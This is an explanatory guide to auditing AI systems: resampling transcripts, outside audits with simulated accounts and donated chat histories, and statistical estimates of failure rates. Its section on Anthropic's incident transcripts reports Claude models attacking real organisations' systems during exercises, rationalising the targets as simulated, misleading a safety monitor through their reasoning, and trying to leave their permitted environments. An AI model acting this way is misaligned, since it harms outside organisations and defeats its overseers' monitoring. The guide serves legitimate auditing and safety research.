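Replay shows what a model does in a real situation but not why. To find the cause of a failure, an auditor can use a method researchers call resampling. She cuts the transcript shortly before the failure, changes one piece of evidence, generates many continuations, and compares them with continuations of the unedited transcript.

Suppose the housing assistant left a second payslip out of one tenant's draft. The auditor cuts the log just after the assistant has read the documents and generates 50 new drafts from there. Thirty leave out the payslip, so the original failure was not a rare result. Both payslips name the same employer, so she changes the name on the second and generates another 50 drafts. If only four of these leave it out, the assistant had probably been treating the two payslips as copies of the same document. An invented application might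 never have revealed this, because the auditor would have had to think of giving the tenant two jobs with one employer.

If only one of the first 50 drafts had left the payslip out, she would need far more drafts to see whether the edit made any difference.

### Anthropic's incident transcripts

Anthropic used resampling to investigate the incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity exercises. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. In July 2026, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was the model's repeated statements to that effect in its reasoning.

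In September, Anthropic corrected that account. It now thinks the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it carry on. Anthropic also admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the transcript in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the output this way in its reasoning at only about 1% of steps. It described the output as part of the simulation at 72% of steps and didn't address the question at 27%.

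The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because nobody asked it the question during the incident and the copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. But even when the model did take a view, it was nearly always wrong. Although the instruction justified some initial scepticism, it was a poor reason to remain sceptical through almost 1,900 actions.

Researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of continuations in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations with or without the added signs. This is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted only because it thought the target was simulated, making it doubt that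 should have stopped it much more often.

When one added line stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came at the end of the model's input, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anyone testing a warning should therefore also check whether it still works several turns later.

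The edits pointed to a different cause for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of continuations to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read information without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

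An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but this more reassuring outcome was lucky. When researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of continuations. Adding to the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real raised the figure to 100%. Even a neutral addition raised it to 14%, so an auditor who edits a transcript should include a neutral edit for comparison.

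Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a scanner that looks for dangerous behaviour. The scanner flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the reasoning and about 50% when it wasn't. An auditor can run her own scanner both ways and read the transcripts where the results differ.

### Testing newer models in similar situations

Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now built such scenarios with an internal version of Petri and added them to its pre-release testing. The table shows how often models took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in a simulated security exercise, and how often they tried to leave their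 permitted environment during other technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the permitted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in the security exercise they had higher rates than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The right-hand column is better evidence of general progress. Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the exact rates, because the auditor model was used to provoke harmful actions and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use.

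In another scenario, based on the Hugging Face break-in, none of the production models attacked. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs, so an attack was at least possible in the scenario.

Evaluation awareness makes the results of the security exercise hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. In a real environment they might have stopped, or they might have explained away the evidence that it was real, as Mythos 5 did. AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 during its own testing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved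 training or because they recognised the test.

### Limits of resampling

An edit can look out of place, and made-up tool outputs can reveal the simulation. A continuation also includes everything that came before it in the transcript, so a model may misbehave partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving. This is a particular problem when one model continues another's transcript. At the main decision points, Opus 5 usually backed off more often than the models that had caused the incidents, but it almost never backed off in the research model's transcript. That might reflect its own tendencies or the influence of several hundred earlier actions it hadn't chosen.

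Anthropic used language models to grade the continuations and could not check every label by hand. It trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both sets of transcripts.

Anthropic still says that it trusts a model's reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising, since relying on the model's reasoning led the company to the wrong explanation in July. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Normally, 13% of Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible real-world harm, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. A well-controlled edit is probably better evidence of what caused an action.

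The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. Outsiders can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning, but they need access to the model to repeat the resampling.

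## Auditing without the operator's cooperation

Journalists and academic researchers usually can't see an operator's private records, and a regulator may have to start before the operator has handed anything over. If the product is public, they can still open accounts to test it, collect the records that users hold, and watch willing people use it.

### Five designs from 2014

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) first classified these methods in *Auditing Algorithms*. They took the idea from field experiments on discrimination. US government economists developed such experiments in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing, and later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names like Emily and Lakisha.

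| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and its behaviour depends on the data it receives |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their records | Hard to find a representative sample or identify causes |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automatic queries and saves the results | Doesn't act like a user; may break the platform's terms |
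| Sock-puppet audit | Runs simulated accounts that pose as users | Deceives the platform, with legal risks |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays people, or asks volunteers, to act as testers | Paying enough testers is expensive |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising. The Ada Lovelace Institute later described six methods for regulators, including one that Sandvig and colleagues had not listed, querying a platform through its official programming interface (API).

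In 2014, user audits often relied on surveys, and Sandvig and colleagues warned that people can badly misreport their own behaviour. Chatbots have eased this problem because they save conversations word for word.

### Simulated accounts

An auditor who wants to know how a service treats a certain kind of user can proceed as follows:

1. Choose one feature to vary, such as a stated age of 15 or 30.
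2. Create several accounts of each kind, with the same location and type of device.
3. Have a script or a language model use each account as that person would, over days or weeks.
4. Save everything the account receives, with the time and any version number.
5. Compare the groups.

An auditor needs several identical accounts because the results of personalised services vary for many reasons. If two accounts with the same history, both registered to 15-year-olds, differ in 10% of their recommendations, a 12% difference between a 15-year-old's account and a 30-year-old's is weak evidence that age matters.

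*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits with real users can't show how the same person would have fared with a different profile. Simulated accounts can show this, but they are cruder than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors, gave each simulated user a single interest, whereas real adolescents have several. The accounts were also new, and platforms adjust their recommendations as they learn about a user. The main data collection covered four topics in one location for ten days, with people monitoring the accounts throughout.

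Like other targeted tests, test accounts can't show how many users of each kind exist, even if they are perfectly realistic. If an auditor runs 50 accounts that follow extreme dieting and 50 that follow football, she chose that even split. She can report what the platform shows each kind of account, but the average over all 100 describes only her test accounts.

### Simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots

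When auditing a chatbot, a language model can play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. A model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model judged the chatbot's replies.

When a chatbot set a limit, for example by declining to give a diagnosis, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Everything before that point was identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the teenager's behaviour. Pushing back raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the increase appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots. The comparison excludes chatbots that never set a limit, so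 it provides little evidence about the most permissive ones.

Across 32,555 conversations, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When given instructions that the user was a teenager and that they should focus on safety, they failed 24.9%. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

These rates don't describe real teenagers, because clinicians chose situations in which something could go wrong and researchers decided how often the simulated teenager resisted. In a comparison of two candidate simulators, clinicians rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. That is encouraging for single conversations but doesn't validate the mix of situations and resistance. In the medical chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better than real people,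 which is a reason for caution.

Mock and colleagues also reached the models through APIs rather than the apps teenagers use, which may have different instructions and filters. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses this choice for outside auditors. Querying a copy of a chatbot with a program is faster and probably cheaper than typing into the actual product, but if the copy lacks the product's guardrails, the auditor shouldn't use it to judge anything those guardrails are meant to stop.

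### Donated histories and requests for one's own data

Volunteers can give researchers records of their real use of an AI system. Some install a recorder, such as a browser extension that saves each page. A recorder can capture what a feed displayed, but volunteers know from the first day that they are being recorded and may avoid embarrassing searches. Others donate their existing conversation history. They had most of those conversations before they heard of the study, although volunteers can delete some before donating.

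In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), donors consented on the study's website and could withdraw later. A program in their browser removed names and contact details before any data left their computer. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers kept no link between donors and their data, which protected donors' identities but meant they could not have their histories deleted afterwards.

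Auditors can obtain records without the operator's agreement, because Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from 300 people who had used this right. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes the contents, which include each message and reply, the time and the model used. Tenants could make similar requests to the housing office, though each would get only her own records.

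The operator prepares the copy of an account's data, so it may be incomplete. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) tested for this on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with simulated accounts. The researchers logged everything the accounts did, then requested the accounts' data and compared it with their own logs, much as an auditor with access would look for a known transaction.

Volunteers are not a random sample, and they have usually been through several rounds of selection. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recruited 2,884 regular ChatGPT users from a site for paid research participants, but only 767 (27%) finished and donated their histories. Suppose 60% of those donors had received a dangerous answer. If nothing is known about the other 2,117 people, the share among all 2,884 could be from 16% to 89%. The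 plausible range is surely narrower, but more donors of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

### Health advice in 15,555 real conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health, and these came from 754 people. A language model scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply. The researchers called a score of 3 or below high-risk.

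Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Questions about symptoms were high-risk in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information.

The researchers then had the judge score 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with what the user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of those first rated low-risk became high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because a plan that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an illness. ChatGPT may not have had access to all the earlier disclosures, since its memory of past conversations depends on the version and the user's settings. The result therefore shows that the advice may not have suited the person, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT failed to use information it had.

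The "one in five" figure should also be read with caution. The donors were paid online workers in India and Pakistan, mostly young and male. Longer conversations had more chances of a low score because they contained more replies. One researcher read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but nobody checked how many the judge had missed, and no clinician scored the replies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that tests built on invented cases are likely to miss these harms. That is plausible, particularly for the effect of earlier disclosures, but they did not run such tests for comparison.

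### Using both

Donated histories can point to possible problems, which an auditor can then test for with simulated accounts. The histories suggest that fitness advice goes wrong when a user has mentioned an illness before. To test this on the current product, an auditor can create pairs of accounts. In one account, the user mentions a stomach ulcer on Monday and asks for a fasting plan on Thursday. In the other, the user describes a healthy stomach on Monday and makes the same request on Thursday. If both get the same plan without a warning, the chatbot is not adapting its advice to the illness, which the histories alone couldn't establish.

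An auditor can also use the histories to correct the simulations. She can count how often donors push back after a refusal, copy how they do it, and drop scenarios that don't resemble real use. She can also run the same scanner on both sets of conversations. If simulated users write three full sentences where donors write four words, she should fix the simulator before relying on its results.

Simulated accounts can then cover people who are scarce among the donors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had only 21 donors aged 36 or over in Pakistan, and an auditor could script more conversations for that group. These would show her how the chatbot treats such users, but she would need a population survey or the operator's figures to learn how common they are. She can weight donors by age and sex to match those figures, but she can't weight them by how willing they are to share a humiliating conversation.

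### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from very large platforms. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts. For internal data, a national regulator has to vet them against seven criteria. Among other things, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study "systemic" risks in the EU. A journalist therefore can't use the second route on their own.

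Access to public data depends heavily on the company. Axel Bruns's Snurblog reports that about three quarters of applications to X failed, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide such data, according to *The DSA Two Years On* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

The internal route opened in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by May 19. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference on September 16 that regulators had not approved any.

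Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their team was refused TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. The team applied on the first day they could, through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It rejected the application in February for failing five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

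After approval, the regulator sends the platform a formal request, which the platform can ask to amend. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without having seen it, and Bruns describes the platforms' catalogues of available data as superficial. When the data arrives, researchers can check it against the posts shown to simulated accounts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) made this comparison for TikTok and Instagram, but queried the APIs weeks or months after the accounts were shown the posts, so some missing posts may have been deleted in between.

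The scheme is starting to cover chatbots. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, and has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers should then be able to apply for its data, though the record so far suggests a long wait.

### Terms, bans and new versions

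Most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts or automatic queries. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote their paper, one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under US computer-crime law. In 2020, a US federal court held, in a case brought by Sandvig and others, that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. In Europe, Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not use their contracts to ban scraping by researchers who qualify for public data. Neither the US ruling nor the EU decision makes every simulated user lawful. For example, an outsider who sent the housing office an application from an invented tenant without the office's agreement might be committing fraud.

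Platforms also block accounts they suspect, and losing those accounts can bias the result. Suppose a platform blocks 20 of an auditor's 50 dieting accounts and none of her football accounts. The 30 remaining dieting accounts may be the ones that behaved least intensely, so she should report how many accounts she lost from each group and when.

A product may change during a study. If an auditor tests 15-year-olds in March and 30-year-olds in April, an update could look like an effect of age, so she should run both groups at the same time. She can also send a few fixed questions every day and look for a sudden change in the answers. Donated histories often span many versions. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and GPT-5.2 then did better in two of them, so their overall rate doesn't describe any one version.

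### "The tests were unrepresentative"

Operators usually respond to an unwelcome outside audit by saying that its tests don't reflect real use. They are right if the auditor has presented the failure rate in her own scenarios as the rate among users. A newspaper that cited *SAFE-Teen* to claim that "chatbots fail teenagers 43% of the time" would be making this mistake. The objection is also valid if the auditor tested an API without the app's safeguards, or attributed an old version's failures to the current one.

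The objection fails when an audit tests an absolute claim, such as that an app always directs users who mention self-harm to help, because one well-documented failure disproves the claim. The objection is also weak when an audit compares matched accounts. A chatbot that gives in when a teenager pushes back has a fault even if few teenagers push back, though the operator may fairly dispute how much harm results.

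The operator usually has the records needed to determine how common a failure is. Before publication, an auditor can send the operator her test conversations and ask how often similar ones occur, over what period, and how they were counted. If the operator refuses to answer, she should report the failure without a rate.

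## Estimating how often a failure occurs in realistic use

An auditor with access to an operator's records and staff can estimate how common a failure is by combining logs, tests and seeded errors.

### The formula

For each kind of situation that the system meets, the auditor multiplies three numbers. She then adds up the results:

**expected rate = sum over kinds of situation of (exposure × conditional failure rate × share of failures not caught)**

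Exposure is the share of realistic use in which a given kind of situation arises. The auditor estimates it from the logs, after correcting the counts if a scanner sorted them. She uses targeted tests to estimate the conditional failure rate, which is how often the system fails when that kind of situation arises. She uses seeded errors to estimate what share of failures gets past the people and checks, and observation to help her judge whether caseworkers handled the seeded drafts like any others. The kinds of situation have to cover all use without overlapping, so one of them is usually "everything else".

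Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used a closely related formula for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Trials of such software include far more cancers than ordinary screening does, because otherwise they would take too long. The mix of easy and difficult cancers may also differ. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, difficult cancers make up 20% of the cancers in the trial and 10% of those in the clinic. The same readers using the same software miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial but would miss 18.9% in the clinic.

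The formula counts all failures equally. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of AI in the New York courts, Williams (2026) divides risk into how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often failures occur. At a housing office, a payment that is £2 too low and a wrongful refusal would each count as one wrong decision, so the auditor should also run the calculation for serious errors alone.

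### A worked estimate

Suppose a second, smaller housing office uses the same kind of assistant and also claims that fewer than 0.1% of its issued decisions are wrong. The office decides 40,000 applications a year, and its logs show that 6% of them involve self-employed income. The auditor writes 600 test applications modelled on ones in the logs, 200 with self-employed income and 400 without. She also plants 30 errors in the caseworkers' queue, and the caseworkers catch 12 of them (40%).

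| Kind of application | Number a year | Wrong drafts in tests | Expected wrong drafts | Expected wrong decisions (60% not caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed income | 2,400 | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 300 | 180 |
| All others | 37,600 | 4 of 400 (1%) | 376 | 226 |
| Total | 40,000 | | 676 | 406 |

That is 1.0% of decisions, ten times the claimed rate. To keep wrong decisions to the claimed 40 a year, caseworkers would have to catch about 94% of the wrong drafts. The assistant handles ordinary applications well, but there are so many of them that they account for more than half of the expected wrong decisions.

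With only thirty seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 290 to 510 wrong decisions.

The tests on ordinary applications add even more uncertainty. Four failures in 400 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 2.5%, or about 150 to 960 wrong drafts a year. The range for self-employed applications is narrower, at about 210 to 430. Exposure hardly matters here, because the estimate would rise by only 28 decisions if 7% of applications involved self-employed income instead of 6%.

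Allowing for chance in both the tests and the seeded errors gives a range of roughly 220 to 760 wrong decisions, or 0.6% to 1.9%. Even the low end is well above the claimed figure. If the auditor has money for more tests, she should spend most of it on ordinary applications.

This range accounts only for chance variation. It would be too narrow, too high or too low if the test applications or seeded errors differed from real ones.

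### Checking the estimate directly

The auditor can check her estimate without using the formula. Experts review 300 randomly chosen cases, deciding each one again, and find that the office got nine wrong. That is an error rate of 3%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 5.6%. If the true rate were 1.0%, a sample of 300 would contain nine or more errors only about 0.4% of the time.

Part of the gap could still be due to chance. If the true rate were 1.9%, the top of her range, nine or more failures would occur about 12% of the time. But she should suspect a problem with the estimate, which has three obvious possible causes.

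Her tests may have missed a kind of case, such as tenants who moved house during the month. If 5% of tenants moved and the assistant got half of their drafts wrong, that would add almost 600 wrong decisions and raise the rate to about 2.5%.

The seeded errors may have been easier to spot than real ones. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if caseworkers caught none of the real errors, 676 wrong drafts would produce a rate of only 1.7%.

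Caseworkers may also be introducing errors into correct drafts. Strigini and colleagues' equation includes these errors, but the simpler formula leaves them out. If caseworkers wrongly changed 1% of the 39,324 correct drafts, they would add about 390 wrong decisions, nearly doubling the estimate. The auditor can look for this by comparing the draft with the issued decision in each of the nine cases.

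Seeded errors may make reviewers look better than they are. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people grew more reluctant to report one, though their ability to tell targets from other items didn't consistently change. If seeded errors make mistakes seem common, caseworkers may catch more than usual.

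The size of this effect among caseworkers is hard to estimate. In the studies, it was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and caseworkers rarely get that feedback. The studies also tested visual search rather than reading files, and the smaller ones tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checking financial drafts looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate.

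A catch rate as low as 40% is plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the particular difficulty with omissions that Litvak found in AI reviewers. Litvak also says nobody knows how his planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and few auditors could say more about their own planted errors.

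### The same check in American food benefits

The United States already makes this kind of direct check in SNAP, its food-benefit programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state draws a random sample of households every month. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted a payment as an error if it was more than $56 too high or too low. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

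SNAP's error rate is a share of the money paid, so an auditor can't compare it with the 3% of decisions at the housing office. The interviews can also reveal income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which the housing experts would miss because they read only the files. Leaving out such cases fits the office's definition of a wrong decision, but the auditor should explain in the written finding that they are not included.

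Even a random sample describes only the population it came from. SNAP's public data, for example, leave out households that reviewers found ineligible. When Chohlas-Wood calculated state error rates from these data, most were a few percentage points below the official rates.

A direct check is better evidence of the current overall rate than the formula, provided the sample is large enough. The auditor still needs the formula if she wants to know where the errors arise, or what would happen if the office hired better reviewers or received more self-employed applicants.

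### When no failures turn up

Suppose the experts had found no wrong decisions among the 300. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent random cases all turn out right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the failure rate were above about 1%, 300 cases would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Zero failures in 300 cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. She would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to support the office's claim of less than 0.1%, and about three million to support a claim of less than one in a million.

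*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When a study reports zero harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A less thorough search raises the bound. For example, if the experts recognise only 60% of wrong decisions, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

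The bound doesn't work for hand-picked tests. Suppose the auditor writes 3,000 applications, all from tenants with ordinary payslips, and the assistant gets every one right. The rule would put the error rate below 0.1%, but self-employed applicants alone could account for 300 wrong drafts a year, or 0.75% of all drafts. The bound applies only to a population she sampled at random, and she wrote these cases herself. It also fails if the 3,000 applications are small variations on ten invented tenants.

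If she had picked unusually difficult cases, 3,000 correct drafts might be more reassuring than the same result from a random sample, but she still couldn't use them to estimate how often the drafts fail in realistic use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures matter even if they happen only once in a million uses, and an auditor can rarely test a sample large enough to find them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from a small test set in which none occurred.

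*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a method that relies on a model's answers to the same request varying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small safety-trained model. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

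Jones and colleagues call a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This gives them a measure of how close each request comes to causing a failure, even if no failure has occurred. They then proceed in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
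3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

If the line is straight, the riskiest request gets more dangerous in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Write its elicitation probability as 1 in 10ᵏ. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests then shrinks *k* by the same proportion. In this invented example, *k* falls by a third each time:

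| Number of requests | *k* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across all their settings, which included smaller test sets. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

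They also forecast the share of requests that would routinely produce the behaviour, which is closer to what an auditor needs to estimate a rate. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A third forecast covered the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which can be high even if each request is very unlikely to cause one.

These are good results for failures that nobody had yet seen, but the conditions were favourable. The same model wrote both the test requests and the later ones, after receiving one instruction per substance. In most of the experiments, the "failure" was one particular harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test set, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions.

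### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real requests marked as toxic in the WildChat collection to test the forecast of the highest risk. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

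Jones and colleagues identify two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The scores may not follow a straight line, so that the risk rises faster than predicted. The test set may also lack a rare kind of request that occurs in real use. If one request in 5,000 uses an especially effective trick, a test set of 250 will probably contain none, and the forecast will then miss the trick's effect. The forecast did worse on real requests, possibly because they are more varied than the ones Jones and colleagues generated.

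Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. On the toxic requests, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. The method could help developers but not auditors, who have to assess the model as they receive it.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can measure each request's risk with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating each request to the original model.

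Other groups are improving on this. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of the sampling to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a method using 1,024 labelled answers mostly matched direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000. However, when the altered model seldom produces the relevant failures, reweighted estimates can be far too low, or far too high because one rare failure dominates the result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates are harmful too, because they can direct auditing effort to the wrong place.

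Measuring a few requests precisely may reveal little about the rest. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, a small model, the most dangerous rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They also accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen requests, but they had split the reworded requests at random, so the test set probably contained other versions of many of the requests they were forecasting.

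An auditor can reasonably treat a high forecast as a reason to investigate, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the test set is less varied than real use.

### Changing use, dependence and adaptation

All these estimates assume that future use will resemble the use the auditor measured. If the share of self-employed applicants at the housing office doubled to 12%, the same assistant and caseworkers would produce about 570 wrong decisions a year instead of 406. The auditor can quickly update the formula if she knows about the change. A new kind of application is harder to allow for, because she has no failure rate for it. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of request.

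Multiplying averages can also mislead, because cases that are difficult for the assistant may be difficult for caseworkers too. Suppose half of all applications are easy and half are hard. The assistant gets 1% of the easy drafts wrong and 9% of the hard ones, and caseworkers miss 10% of the errors in easy drafts and 90% of those in hard ones. Multiplying the average failure rate of 5% by the average miss rate of 50% gives 2.5%. The correct calculation treats each half separately:

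0.5 × 1% × 10% + 0.5 × 9% × 90% = 4.1%

The auditor therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of application. In the worked estimate she used 40% for both kinds, because 30 seeded errors were too few to split between them. Strigini and colleagues warn that a class can still have the same problem if it mixes easier and harder cases.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Suppose the supplier halves the assistant's errors, from 676 wrong drafts to 338. At the old catch rate, the office would issue about 203 wrong decisions. But caseworkers who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully. If they caught only 10%, the office would issue about 304, and half of the expected improvement would be lost. Strigini and colleagues expected readers to become more complacent or more skilled at noticing the machine's failures, so they trusted their formula mainly for small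 changes.

Applicants can adapt faster than staff. If a certain phrase in the free-text box makes the assistant propose too much money, perhaps one applicant in 10,000 will use it by accident. Once somebody posts it in a tenants' group chat, hundreds may use it in a week. The auditor's estimate of how often the phrase causes a failure would still be correct, but her estimate of how often applicants use it would be far too low.

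## Resolving disagreements in the evidence and writing the finding

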